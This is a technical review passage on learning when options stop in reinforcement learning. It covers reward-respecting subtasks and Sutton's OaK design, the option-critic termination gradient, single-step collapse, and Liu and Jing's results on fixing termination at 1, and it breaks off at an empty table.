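The only subtask was for the hallway, with a bonus weight of 1. The main-task estimates were still at 0 when the agent learned the option, so stopping was worth 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. The learned option goes around the penalty area. In the second room, it returns to the hallway from nearby cells but heads for the goal from cells closer to it, since the reward at the goal is also 1.

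The agent then learned models of the option and of the four single actions from 50,000 random steps, and planned with them. Sutton and colleagues measured progress by the number of times the planner evaluated an option or action in a state. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single actions alone. An option that took the shortest path to the hallway, straight through the penalty area, made planning slower than having no option, because the planner had to evaluate five choices per state instead of four and the extra choice was rarely part of a good route.

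The size of the bonus determines how much reward the option will give up to collect it. Suppose a detour takes four extra steps and avoids three penalties of 1. With γ₀ = 0.99, a four-step delay reduces a payment of 1 by about 0.04, so the detour is worth taking. It reduces a payment of 100 by about 3.9, which is more than the penalties. The experiments showed this pattern:

| Bonus weight | Learned option | Planning |
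|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | avoids the penalty area, and heads more for the goal in the second room | fastest at first, slower later |
| 1 | avoids the penalty area on its way to the hallway | much faster than with the shortest-path option |
| 10 | between the options for 1 and 100 | still had an advantage |
| 100 | takes the shortest path to the hallway | slow, like the shortest-path option |

A second experiment used a version of Four Rooms with a penalty area. The researchers gave the agent one subtask for each of the four hallways, all with a bonus weight of 1, and compared the resulting reward-respecting options with three other sets. Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions, which follow the large-scale layout of the environment, and options from option-critic, a method that trains options directly on the main task's return.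 Planning with single actions alone was slower at first than planning with eigenoptions, but it eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any of the option sets. This difference may mean little, because many of the estimates exceeded the highest possible value.

The result for option-critic is surprising because its options also pursue the main task's reward. Sutton and colleagues found that these options reached the goal reliably but performed poorly in states the agent seldom visited, while the planner updated states from all over the grid. They add that option-critic has no stopping values distinct from the estimated state values and that it rarely produced four distinct, useful options.

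These comparisons favour planning with reward-respecting options once the agent has them. They exclude the experience needed to learn the options and their models, so they don't show whether the whole process saves time on a single task. The researchers also chose the hallways and the bonus weights by hand, and they gave each cell its own feature, which avoids errors from sharing weights between states.

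### Subtasks that ignore the main reward

A shortest-path subtask fits the same equation. Its cumulant is −1 per step, and its stopping value is 0 at the subgoal and minus infinity everywhere else. *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still trains its options this way. Each training episode ends at the subgoal, and the agent saves the option's policy once the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time and its last 100 episodes are within a set limit.

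Eigenoptions also don't use the main reward. Their cumulant is the increase in a feature that reflects the layout of the environment. Without discounting, the increases along a path add up to the feature's final value minus its initial value. An eigenoption therefore solves a stopping problem in which the reward before stopping is zero and the stopping value z(s) is the feature. It should stop where it can't raise the feature any further.

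Ignoring the main reward can be an advantage when non-zero rewards are sparse. Lintunen and Machado (2026) argue in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that methods that derive options from reward have no signal to build on in such cases. The argument applies to reward-respecting subtasks if the agent sets the bonus weight from experience, because a weight that has never risen above 0 gives no bonus. The two-room experiment avoided this problem because the researchers set the weight to 1 themselves.

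Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns ten options from the screen images of Atari games. Each option is trained to raise or lower one slowly changing feature and stops with a fixed probability of 0.2 at every step, so it runs for five steps on average, about a third of a second of play. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards, Wayfarer's median score was 5,108, compared with 2,524 for DreamerV3, an agent that plans with a learned model, and 0 for two established agents without options. Across ten difficult games, options raised the median score, measured relative to human play, by a factor of 2.5 halfway through training, and the mean by a factor of 1.2.

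When Lintunen and Machado switched termination off to see what the options had learned, one option in the game *Private Eye* navigated streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. The agent could evidently benefit from running such options briefly, without learning where each one should stop. But they did not test reward-respecting subtasks or a learned stopping rule, so their results don't show whether either would have helped.

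### The OaK architecture

Reward-respecting subtasks are a central part of OaK ("options and knowledge"), Richard Sutton's proposed design for an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) lists OaK as the eleventh of twelve steps in a research programme. In the tenth step, the agent turns its highest-ranked features into reward-respecting subtasks, learns an option for each, learns a model of each option and plans with these models.

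In OaK, the agent also judges a stopping value by whether the resulting option helps it plan. If the option's model is never useful for planning, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and creates a subtask for another feature.

The Alberta Plan also proposes an "option keyboard" with one key per feature. A robot might have a key for being at its charger and another for holding a cup. In one version of the design, pressing both keys defines a subtask with the usual rewards and a stopping value proportional to the sum of the two features. The robot would then learn an option for bringing the cup to the charger, a goal that neither key specifies alone.

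Sutton presented OaK in a 2025 talk. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of that talk, the agent also constructs the features themselves, all components learn continually, and each learned weight has its own step size, which the agent adjusts from experience. Data Party THU's *Can the OaK Architecture Unlock General AI?*, a summary of the design, gives the objective of a subtask as the expected value of

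(sum of rewards until stopping) + κφ(S_T) + V(S_T)

where φ is the feature, S_T is the state where the option stops, and κ determines the size of the bonus. In the corridor example, κ was 1 and φ was 1 at the doorway. With κ = 0, the ties return and the option has no reason to run for more than one step.

OaK remains largely a plan. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton said he couldn't yet show large-scale examples, mainly because neural networks still can't reliably learn continually. They may forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn anything new. This is a particular problem for reward-respecting subtasks because each stopping value depends on the agent's current estimates for the main task, so every change in those estimates can move the points where its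 options stop. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton has since left Keen Technologies with his colleague Khurram Javed to found Oak Lab, a research lab for learning from experience.

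## Learning when to stop from the task's return: option-critic

A reward-respecting subtask adds a bonus for stopping in certain states, so a designer or an algorithm must choose those states. Option-critic (Bacon et al., 2017) requires the designer to choose only the number of options, not any bonuses or subgoals. The agent learns the option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together, adjusting them to increase the main task's return.

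Most earlier methods first searched for subgoals, meaning states that seemed worth reaching, and then learned a policy for each one. Bacon and colleagues object that the search is hard to scale up, and that learning the policies can take as much data and computation as solving the whole task. Much of the benefit came only when the agent reused its options in similar tasks. Bacon and colleagues wanted an agent to learn options within a single task without slowing its learning.

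Option-critic is named after actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic estimates values used to improve those choices. In option-critic, the actor includes the termination functions and both levels of policy.

### The value on arrival

Since the agent now has several options to train, let β(s,o) be the probability that option o stops on arrival in state s. The value on arrival, U, averages the values of continuing and stopping:

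U(s,o) = (1−β(s,o)) Q(s,o) + β(s,o) V(s)

As before, V(s) is the average of Q(s,o′) over the options o′ that the policy over options may pick, weighted by their probabilities μ(o′|s). With U, the earlier one-step equation for an option's value shortens to

Q(s,o) = E[ R₁ + γ₀U(S₁,o) | S₀ = s ]

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, write U in a shorter form, using the option advantage A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s):

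U(s,o) = Q(s,o) − β(s,o) A(s,o)

The advantage is positive when continuing is better than choosing again. A higher chance of stopping then lowers U, whereas it raises U when continuing is worse.

### The termination gradient

This suggests whether to raise or lower β in a single state, but changing β also affects what happens later. The termination gradient theorem accounts for those later effects.

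Suppose each β(s,o) is a smooth function, such as a sigmoid, of adjustable parameters ϑ. The derivation assumes that ϑ affects only the termination functions, so the option policies and the probabilities μ stay fixed when ϑ changes. It then goes as follows:

1. Differentiating U(s,o) with the product rule gives three terms:
   ∂U(s,o)/∂ϑ = (∂β(s,o)/∂ϑ)(V(s) − Q(s,o)) + (1−β(s,o)) ∂Q(s,o)/∂ϑ + β(s,o) ∂V(s)/∂ϑ
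2. V(s) − Q(s,o) is the option advantage with its sign reversed, so the first term equals −(∂β(s,o)/∂ϑ)A(s,o). This is the immediate effect of changing the stopping probability in s.
3. V(s) averages the option values with fixed weights μ(o′|s), so its derivative averages their derivatives with the same weights. The other two terms therefore add up to the expected value of ∂Q(s,O)/∂ϑ, where O is the option in control once the old one has either stopped or continued.
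4. With the option in control given, ϑ has no influence on the next reward or the next state. The one-step equation for Q then gives ∂Q(s,O)/∂ϑ = γ₀E[∂U(S₁,O)/∂ϑ].
5. Substituting this into the first equation gives
   ∂U(s,o)/∂ϑ = −(∂β(s,o)/∂ϑ)A(s,o) + γ₀E[∂U(S₁,O)/∂ϑ]

As Harb and colleagues point out, the last line has the form of a Bellman equation, with −(∂β/∂ϑ)A in the place of the reward. Its solution is therefore a discounted sum of that quantity over all later arrivals:

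∂U(s₁,o₀)/∂ϑ = −Σ d(s,o) (∂β(s,o)/∂ϑ) A(s,o)

The sum is over all state-option pairs. The weight d(s,o) = Σₜ γ₀ᵗ Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s, Oₜ = o) is the expected discounted number of times the agent arrives in s with o running. Counting starts at s₁, with o₀ still running, because the first chance to stop comes after the first action.

The advantage depends on ϑ, but its derivative doesn't appear in the result because the later terms of the sum already include that effect. An agent can therefore improve its termination functions using its current values, without predicting how those values will change.

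Following the gradient makes an option less likely to stop where its advantage is positive and more likely where its advantage is negative. Bacon and colleagues compare this with interruption, which ends an option wherever its advantage is negative. Gradient updates change the stopping probability gradually and store the result in the option, so the agent doesn't need to compare values again each time it runs that option.

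A companion theorem gives the gradient of the return with respect to θ, the parameters of the option policies. The gradient is the sum of (∂π(a|s,o)/∂θ)Q(s,o,a) over actions, states and options, again weighted by discounted visits. Here Q(s,o,a) is the value of taking action a in state s while option o is running. Because this value includes the rewards that later options collect, training also favors actions that lead to states where later options can collect more reward.

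Both theorems remain in use. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2026 paper, restates them for neural networks that divide their work among specialised parts.

### The algorithm line by line

The basic version keeps a table of estimates Q(s,o,a). The value Q(s,o) is their average under the option's policy. The agent first picks an option with an ε-soft rule, which usually chooses the option with the highest estimate but with probability ε chooses at random. It then repeats these steps until the episode ends:

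1. The running option's policy picks an action a in state s. The agent observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. The critic computes the error
   δ = r + γ₀[ (1−β(s′,o)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′,o) maxₒ′ Q(s′,o′) ] − Q(s,o,a)
   If s′ ends the episode, the bracket drops out.
3. The critic corrects its estimate, with step size α:
   Q(s,o,a) ← Q(s,o,a) + αδ
4. The agent adjusts the option's policy, with step size α_θ:
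   θ ← θ + α_θ (∂log π(a|s,o)/∂θ) Q(s,o,a)
5. It adjusts the option's termination function, with step size α_ϑ:
   ϑ ← ϑ − α_ϑ (∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ) (Q(s′,o) − V(s′))
6. The option stops with probability β(s′,o), in which case the agent picks again with the ε-soft rule. Otherwise the option keeps control. The state s′ becomes the new s.

The error in step 2 weights both possible outcomes, stopping and continuing, by their probabilities, so the critic doesn't have to wait for the option to stop. Step 5 comes before the random draw in step 6, so the agent learns about stopping in every state it reaches, including those where the option continues. However, it updates only the running option, since only that option's chance of stopping affected the experience.

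The policy samples some actions more often than others, so those actions get more updates. The logarithm in step 4 corrects for this because its derivative divides by the action's probability. Step 5 doesn't need this correction because it doesn't depend on whether the agent stops.

Bacon and colleagues recommend a faster learning rate for the critic than for the actor, so that the values can keep up with the changing options. Their algorithm also departs slightly from the theorem by weighting all visits in an episode equally, whereas the theorem's weight d(s,o) discounts later visits. This biases the estimated gradient, but they judged that the unbiased version would need too much data.

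### One state with two options

Suppose the agent arrives in a state where option A has a value of 2.0 and option B a value of 1.5. If the policy over options always picks the higher-valued option, V is 2.0. If the policy is instead ε-soft with ε = 0.1, it picks A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05, so V is 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.975.

Suppose each β is a sigmoid with its own parameter for this state and starts at 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid is then β(1−β) = 0.25. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 0.25.

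| Choice of options | Running option | Option advantage | Effect on β | β after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | A | 0 | none | 0.5 |
| greedy | B | −0.5 | rises | 0.508 |
| ε-soft | A | 0.025 | falls | 0.4996 |
| ε-soft | B | −0.475 | rises | 0.507 |

Under the greedy rule, stopping A leads back to A, so A's chance of stopping makes no difference to the return. Under the ε-soft rule, stopping A has a 5% chance of switching to B, which lowers the return by 0.5. The expected loss is 0.025, and avoiding it is the only reason to keep A running. Stopping B is much more valuable under either rule because it usually leads to A, the better option.

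The pseudocode in the 2017 paper doesn't specify which V to use in step 5. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) reports that the original implementation for Four Rooms uses the value of the best option, as in the greedy rows, even though the agent chooses with ε = 0.1. The critic's error in step 2 also uses the best option's value.

### Stopping as part of the policy

White counts a discount function as part of the task because changing it can change which policy is best. Changing an option's termination function β can't do this, because the robot still collects the same rewards for the same movements and the main task still discounts them by γ₀. A poor β may make the robot take a worse route, but it doesn't change how the routes rank.

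Option-critic rewards ending an option only if doing so leads to better behaviour in the main task. Its objective has no separate term for when an option should stop. The agent can therefore judge one termination function β to be worse than another by its lower return, a standard it lacks for continuation functions.

In this method, β is another part of the policy. Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, make this explicit by rewriting option-critic's problem as two ordinary decision problems. In the upper one, the state is the environment's state together with the option that has been running, and the action is the option that runs next. The policy switches to a different option o′ with probability β(s,o)μ(o′|s) and otherwise keeps o. The termination function and the policy over options together make up this policy, so any standard algorithm for improving a policy can train both.

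Zhang and Whiteson also describe an earlier formulation by Levy and Shimkin, in which "stop" and "continue" are actions that the agent chooses along with its movements. *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (2019) interprets option-critic the same way, with a termination function that selects action 0 to stop and action 1 to continue.

The termination function still determines how long each sub-policy runs and where an option model predicts it will end. Both can matter a great deal to a planner even when they don't affect the return. When the policy over options in the corridor always picked the door option again, stopping early didn't change the robot's route. In that case, V equals Q in cells 2 and 3, so the termination gradient is 0 there.

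Option-critic therefore does not favor a door option that always runs to the doorway over one that often stops on the way, although a planner could use the first to look ahead to the doorway in a single calculation. A reward-respecting subtask with a doorway bonus distinguishes the two, because an option that stops in cell 2 or 3 loses the bonus.

Bacon and colleagues present option-critic's focus on the main return as an advantage. Subgoal methods train each option on its own reward, without measuring how a change to the option would affect the agent's overall performance. Option-critic measures that effect. But the resulting options won't necessarily end in places that are useful for planning or for another task, because the objective doesn't measure usefulness for either.

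### Four Rooms with a moving goal

In their first experiment, Bacon and colleagues tested whether learned options help an agent recover when its task changes. They used Four Rooms, but the agent had to learn its options from scratch.

The goal was initially in the east doorway. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, every other step gave 0, and γ₀ was 0.99. Each episode started in a random cell. A move failed with probability 1/3, sending the agent to a random empty neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower right room.

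All weights started at 0, so every option initially had a 50% chance of stopping in each cell. The experiment compared option-critic agents with two agents that used single actions, one trained by an actor-critic method and the other by SARSA, which learns the values of actions from experience. The results are averages over 350 runs.

Option-critic learned the first task about as fast as the two agents without options, and it recovered faster than both after the goal moved. Bacon and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other method that could have learned options for this task without needing much more resources than learning with single actions.

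They also reported that agents with four and eight options were more likely to stop near doorways. The agents had been given no information that doorways were useful, so this looked like evidence that an agent could find sensible subgoals from the return alone. The paper maps the four-option agent's termination probabilities but gives no numerical measure of how strongly they concentrate near doorways.

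The faster recovery may not be due to learned stopping. An option-critic agent has several sub-policies as well as several termination functions, and either could have helped it adapt. Separating the two effects would require comparing it with an agent that has the same number of options but always stops them after one action.

### Pinball

The second experiment used the simulated pinball table, where the ball's position and velocity are continuous. At each step, the agent could speed the ball up or slow it down along either axis, for a reward of −5, or do nothing, for a reward of −1. Reaching the target earned a reward of 10,000. Since a lookup table can't hold every possible state, the critic estimated values as weighted sums of smooth, wave-like features.

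Bacon and colleagues tried two, three and four options. The critic's learning rate was 0.01, ten times that of the option policies and termination functions, and the agent chose options with ε = 0.01. They reported that the agent found a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes in all three cases. In an earlier method for the same game, a new option had to go through a 10-episode trial period before the agent could use it.

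In successful runs with four options, the agent used all of them and consistently switched to one near the target. Bacon and colleagues took this as a sign that the options lasted for some time and specialised in different parts of the table. They judged this by looking at the ball's path, and the experiment didn't test how much the stopping points contributed to performance.

### Atari and the margin

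The largest test used four Atari games: *Asterix*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Seaquest* and *Zaxxon*. A neural network received the last four screen images and produced the option values, the option policies and the termination probabilities. Each agent had eight options and used the same settings in every game.

This version saved parameters and data by learning only Q(s,o), not a separate value for every action within every option. It estimated an action's value from the reward and the value on arrival in the next state. The critic learned from stored experience, while the option policies and termination functions learned from the agent's current experience.

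The agents learned usable options in all four games within 200 episodes. In all but *Ms. Pac-Man*, they scored higher than the original DQN, which learns the values of single actions. In a separate *Seaquest* run with two options, one specialised in sequences that moved the player's submarine up and the other in sequences that moved it down.

These agents didn't train their termination functions on the return alone. Bacon and colleagues had found that the termination gradient tended to shorten options over time. They considered this unsurprising, because a policy over single actions can already achieve the best return in any MDP. To counteract it, they added a small margin, ξ = 0.01, to the option advantage in the termination update:

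ϑ ← ϑ − α_ϑ (∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ) (Q(s′,o) − V(s′) + ξ)

In the two-option example with a greedy choice, the margin raises A's advantage from 0 to 0.01, so learning now lowers A's chance of stopping. B's advantage rises from −0.5 to −0.49, which is still negative, so its chance of stopping still increases. An option with a value of 1.995 would have an advantage of −0.005 without the margin and 0.005 with it, so the agent would learn to keep that option running even though A is slightly better.

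The margin thus adds a preference for longer options that isn't in the task's reward. Bacon and colleagues write that option-critic can produce good results without such a preference, though they also mention that some of their experiments penalised switching. They used the margin in all four Atari games, so those results can't support the first claim.

Two other adjustments applied to the option policies. The first rewarded the policies for keeping their choice of actions varied, since they otherwise soon became deterministic. The second subtracted Q(s,o) from the action value in the policy update, which made the updates less noisy. Bacon and colleagues report that the second change substantially improved performance, so the scores don't measure the contribution of learned stopping alone.

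The Atari network also broke an assumption of the theorems. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* that the derivations require separate parameters for the option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options. A table can satisfy this requirement, but in a deep network these components usually share most of their layers. A change to the shared weights that makes an option more likely to stop can also change how it acts.

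Riemer and colleagues derived the gradient for shared parameters. It includes a term for the policy over options, multiplied by β, so the agent improves its choice of options mainly in states where the running option is likely to stop. On Atari games, their corrected method was more stable and learned faster when the options were long.

Later researchers have disputed how much learned stopping contributed to the 2017 results. Liu and Jing found that having more options in Four Rooms still helps even if every option stops after a single action.

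## Why termination trained on the return stops at every step

Training can lead to single-step collapse, in which options stop after every action. The margin that Bacon and colleagues added in their Atari experiments was meant to prevent this. When Harb and colleagues trained option-critic on Atari games with no penalty for stopping, the termination rate soon reached 100%. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the same collapse in the later stages of training. A collapsed agent still has several sub-policies, but it chooses among them again after every action.

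The usual explanation combines remarks from several papers:

1. In an MDP, a policy over single actions can already achieve the best return, so keeping an option running can't raise the best return any further.
2. If the policy over options always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) equals that value. The option advantage Q(s,o) − V(s) is then never positive, so each update raises β(s,o) or leaves it unchanged.
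3. The agent has only noisy estimates of the values, so every option looks second best at times, in every state where it runs.
4. Every stopping probability therefore keeps rising towards 1.

### Why the return doesn't reward persistence

Bacon and colleagues expected options to shrink for the first of these reasons. The theorem behind Q(β) strengthens that reason by showing that, with a greedy choice, stopping more often never lowers the correct values, even if the options are imperfect. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) concludes that if the return is the only objective, it is questionable whether learned options have any benefit over a policy of single actions.

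This explains why the return gives no incentive to keep an option running, but not why training would make it stop at every step. If the best option stops and the agent picks it again, the return is the same as if it had continued. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) uses this equivalence. Its upper level chooses a length along with each option, and running an option once for eight steps has the same effect as running it twice for four. A bonus for varied choices is then enough to keep the longer runs in use, because they don't lower the return.

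The claim about single actions also assumes that the state includes everything relevant. If the running option is the agent's only record of what it is doing, as it may be for the robot with its hand around a cup, stopping at every step could lower the return. Continuing an option can also matter while the agent is still learning. Harb and colleagues argue that options are for agents with limited data and computing time, and the best achievable return doesn't reflect either limit.

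### How noise raises the stopping probability

Suppose two options are equally good in some state, but their estimated values fluctuate. On half of the visits to that state, the running option looks better than the other by 0.1, and on the other half it looks worse by 0.1. These errors average to zero. But with a greedy choice, the advantage is measured against the higher estimate, so it is 0 when the running option looks better and −0.1 when it looks worse, which averages −0.05. The agent therefore learns to stop the running option even though the other is no better.

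If β is a sigmoid that starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.25, β reaches 0.9 after about 1,060 visits and 0.99 after about 8,650. The rise slows because the sigmoid flattens near 1, but no update lowers β. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to this use of the advantage, since noise alone will often make another option look better during learning.

One of the agents in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the greedy baseline. The agent compares each option's value with the highest option value and adds a term to discourage stopping.

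If V(s) instead averages over an ε-soft choice of option, the best option's advantage is positive and an update can lower β. The second step of the argument then fails, but this has little effect when ε is small. In the same example with ε = 0.1, the running option's advantage is 0.005 when it looks better and −0.095 when it looks worse. The average is −0.045, so the drift towards stopping is only a tenth slower.

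If the gap is the same size in both directions, the running option would have to look better on more than 95% of visits for β to fall on average. An option that is clearly the best easily meets this condition, but neither of two similar options does. This may be why the termination rate of Harb and colleagues' agents reached 100% even though they chose options with ε = 0.1.

Similar options are also what option-critic tends to produce. Once β is 1 everywhere, the value on arrival U(s,o) is just V(s), and the value of an action becomes

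Q(s,o,a) = E[ R₁ + γ₀V(S₁) | S₀ = s, A₀ = a ]

The right-hand side doesn't depend on o, so training pushes every option's policy towards the same best actions. As the options become more alike, the true differences between their values shrink, and noise increasingly determines which one looks best. Single-step collapse and similarity between options can therefore reinforce each other.

### Stopping without switching

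Even with a termination rate of 100%, the robot may keep behaving the same way, because it can pick the same option again each time.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, counted terminations and switches to a different option separately. They trained ordinary option-critic with four options in Four Rooms for 5,000 episodes, then tested each of ten training runs on 100 episodes. An average episode took 26.6 steps and had 17.1 terminations but only 7.4 switches, so more than half of the terminations led back to the same option. Each execution of an option lasted 1.46 steps on average, but the agent stayed with the same option for roughly three steps at a time.

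These options had also not collapsed completely, because they sometimes ran for more than one step. A sigmoid's slow approach to 1 would produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

Stopping is harmless only if the agent's next choice is good. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) points out that noise in the value estimates can end an option and then lead the agent to select a worse one. The same error causes both mistakes by making the worse option look best, and an agent that chooses again at every step is exposed to such errors each time.

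### Three results on return-trained termination

Liu and Jing argue that termination trained on the return cannot be a reliable source of better performance. They analyse the rule that they expect the termination gradient to approach:

β(s,o) = 0 if Q(s,o) > V(s), and β(s,o) = 1 otherwise

An option continues only if its value is higher than the value of choosing again, and it stops when the two are equal.

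Proposition 1 covers agents that use the same value estimates to choose options and to stop them, with V(s) equal to the highest option value. The running option's value can't exceed V(s), so the option stops at every step. The agent then makes the same choice as an agent with β fixed at 1 and sees the same outcome. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the two agents behave identically throughout.

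Only the proposition's claim that options stop at every step depends on the rule that ties mean stopping. If ties meant continuing instead, the best option would keep running rather than stop and restart. The robot would act the same way, except perhaps where two different options were tied. The proposition shows that the learned rule makes no difference under these conditions.

Theorem 2 covers agents that choose options by one set of values and stop them by another. An agent that explores has a reason to do this. The upper-confidence-bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to the estimated value of each choice, and the bonus grows while the agent leaves that choice untried. The agent therefore returns to every choice occasionally, in case its early results were unlucky. In Liu and Jing's example, the policy over options includes the bonus but the termination rule doesn't:

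1. There is a single state and two options, each with two actions. Both actions of the good option pay 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. Both actions of the bad option always pay 1/2.
2. The agent tries each action once, starting with the good option. With probability 1/16, both of these trials pay 0. The agent then estimates the good option at 0 and the bad one at 1/2, and the bad option is running.
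3. The bonus for the good option grows until the upper level proposes switching to it. The termination rule ignores the bonus and compares 1/2 with 0, so the bad option continues.
4. The agent never tries the good option again, so its estimate stays at 0. Every further step costs an average of 1/4.

Regret is the total reward an agent can expect to lose compared with always making the best choice. In this example, the regret after T steps is at least 1/16 × 1/4 × (T−2) = (T−2)/64, which grows linearly with T. If β is fixed at 1, the agent switches whenever the upper level proposes it, and its regret is at most 64 ln T + 2.1, which grows only logarithmically.

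The two formulas are bounds, and they cross at about 44,000 steps. Before that, the theorem doesn't guarantee that stopping every time is better, though the real difference may well appear sooner because the logarithmic bound is loose.

Starting afresh in each episode doesn't always solve the problem. Liu and Jing construct a two-step task in which only the bad option is available at the first step, so that option is always running when the agent reaches the second step, where it has a choice.

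The theorem is compatible with the proof by Sutton and colleagues that interruption never lowers the return, because that proof assumes correct values. Here the values are estimates, and the termination rule prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct them.

Liu and Jing also give a case in which the learned rule does better. Suppose the good option always yields 1, the bad one always yields 0, and the good option is running. Under the learned rule, the agent never leaves the good option, and its total loss is 2, from the initial trials. With β fixed at 1, the growing bonus sends the agent back to the bad option by step 11 and repeatedly after that. Resisting exploration therefore helps if the agent has already found the best option, but hurts otherwise.

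The permanent lock-in of Theorem 2 requires a stopping probability β of 0. Option-critic with a greedy baseline never reaches 0 because, as Liu and Jing observe, its updates can only raise β. If β starts at 0.5, an option that looks best still stops at least half the time, so it can slow exploration but can't end it.

An ε-soft baseline comes closer to the theorem's conditions. With ε = 0.1, the bad option in the example has an advantage of 0.025, so training lowers its β. Because β is the output of a sigmoid, it stays above 0, but the agent gets fewer chances to try the good option. The small positive advantage that could protect an option from collapse therefore also discourages exploration.

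Theorem 3 gives a guarantee for agents with β fixed at 1. Such an agent picks an option and then an action at every step, which amounts to picking one pair from a single list. The two-level agent is therefore equivalent to an ordinary agent whose actions are option-action pairs, and it inherits the known guarantee of an exploration method called UCBVI. With high probability, its regret grows roughly like

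√(H × S × D × T)

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, D the number of pairs available in each state, and T the number of steps. The average loss per step therefore shrinks to 0.

This doesn't show that options are useful. In Four Rooms, eight options with four actions each give 32 pairs, so the main term of the bound is about 2.8 times as large as for the four actions alone. Liu and Jing note that the bound is loose when different pairs lead to the same movement. They add that a bonus at each level isn't enough for the guarantee, because the optimistic values must satisfy a Bellman equation.

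### Fixing termination at 1

The 2017 Four Rooms experiment lacked a control with β fixed at 1. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) made a similar comparison possible by defining both full options and mixture policies, which choose a sub-policy again at every step.

Liu and Jing used the control to examine the finding that option-critic performs better in Four Rooms with more options. They kept the 2017 experiment's settings and the goal in the east doorway, and trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. They tested five versions of the grid. In one, moves always succeed. In two, the robot slips to a random neighbouring cell with probability 1/3 or 1/2, and in the other two it jumps to a random cell anywhere in the grid with the same probabilities. The grid results come from 350 training runs per condition.

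They also built two continuous versions with neural networks and ran each configuration 50 times. In one, the agent moves about one unit at a time with some noise. In the other, it controls its acceleration and stops when it hits a wall.

The table shows how many more steps the agent with learned termination took than the agent with β fixed at 1, averaged over the last 100 training episodes. Negative numbers mean that the agent with learned termination did better.

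| Environment | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid, moves always succeed | −23.8% | +0.7% | +11.1% |
| grid, slips with probability 1/3 | −11.6% | −0.9% | +29.9% |
| grid, slips with probability 1/2 | −18.8% | +4.8% | +37.0% |
| grid, jumps with probability 1/3 | −20.0% | +1.8% | +29.9% |
| grid, jumps with probability 1/2 | −14.6% | +5.0% | +20.6% |
| continuous, direct movement | +5.3% | +0.3% | −29.0% |
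| continuous, acceleration | −1.0% | +0.2% | +16.4% |

On the grid, learned termination did better in all five versions with two options, by 11.6% to 23.8%, and did worse in all five with eight options, by 11.1% to 37.0%. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero in all ten cases. The neural results have no consistent direction, and with eight options the intervals are wide enough to include a substantial effect either way.

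Liu and Jing attribute the reversal to exploration. A termination rule has little exploration to block with two options, but with eight the agent has many more to try. This explanation fits the losses with eight options better than the gains with two. The gains may arise because the score comes from training episodes, where every exploratory choice can add steps and an option that keeps running avoids some of those choices. The results show that the contribution of learned termination depends heavily on the number of options, and those for two options don't support the paper's statement that it contributes nothing.

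A second comparison removed part of this problem by testing agents after training. Liu and Jing froze the learned parameters and switched off random actions inside the options, but kept the 10% random choice of options. They then calculated the expected number of steps exactly. In this comparison, every step gave a reward of −1, instead of a reward only at the goal.

| Number of options | Learned termination | β fixed at 1 |
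|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 steps | 963.2 steps |
| 2 | 821.4 steps | 822.3 steps |
| 4 | 377.2 steps | 384.4 steps |
| 8 | 117.4 steps | 122.5 steps |

The differences between the columns are within the margin of error. Both agents improved about eightfold as the number of options rose from one to eight, so the benefit of more options didn't depend on how long the options lasted.

The reward also changed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the gains with two options in the other experiment came from better learned behaviour or from less exploration. Liu and Jing also kept the goal in one place, so they didn't test the 2017 finding that option-critic recovers faster after the goal moves.

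### Why more options helped

Liu and Jing trace the benefit of extra options to a defect in how the option policies learn, which could explain why the options are useful even if their duration isn't the reason.

Each option's policy gives every action a preference score, divides the scores by a temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. The 2017 settings use a temperature of 0.001 and a step size of 0.25, which together multiply each advantage by 250 before it affects the probabilities. If four actions start equally likely, a single update with an advantage of 0.008 raises the sampled action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.71, and one with an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999.

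The agent then almost never tries the other three actions. Updates for the chosen action also have almost no effect, because they shrink as its probability approaches 1. The value estimates are poor early in training, so the action the policy settles on is close to arbitrary.

Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a state if its policy has settled on an action there that no optimal policy would take. When each step has a reward of −1, an option counts as necrotic if the action with the highest preference doesn't shorten the route to the goal. When only the goal is rewarded, it counts as necrotic if its optimal actions have a combined probability below 1%.

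To check that a lack of exploration was the cause, they trained agents in the original sparse-reward task for 500 episodes and copied each one, including the state of its random number generator. For the remaining 500 episodes, one copy continued as before and the other chose a random action 10% of the time. Neither copy took random actions in the final evaluation, so any difference between them had to come from what the copies had learned. The table gives the expected number of steps, averaged over the five versions of the grid.

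| Number of options | Without added exploration | With added exploration |
|---|---|---|
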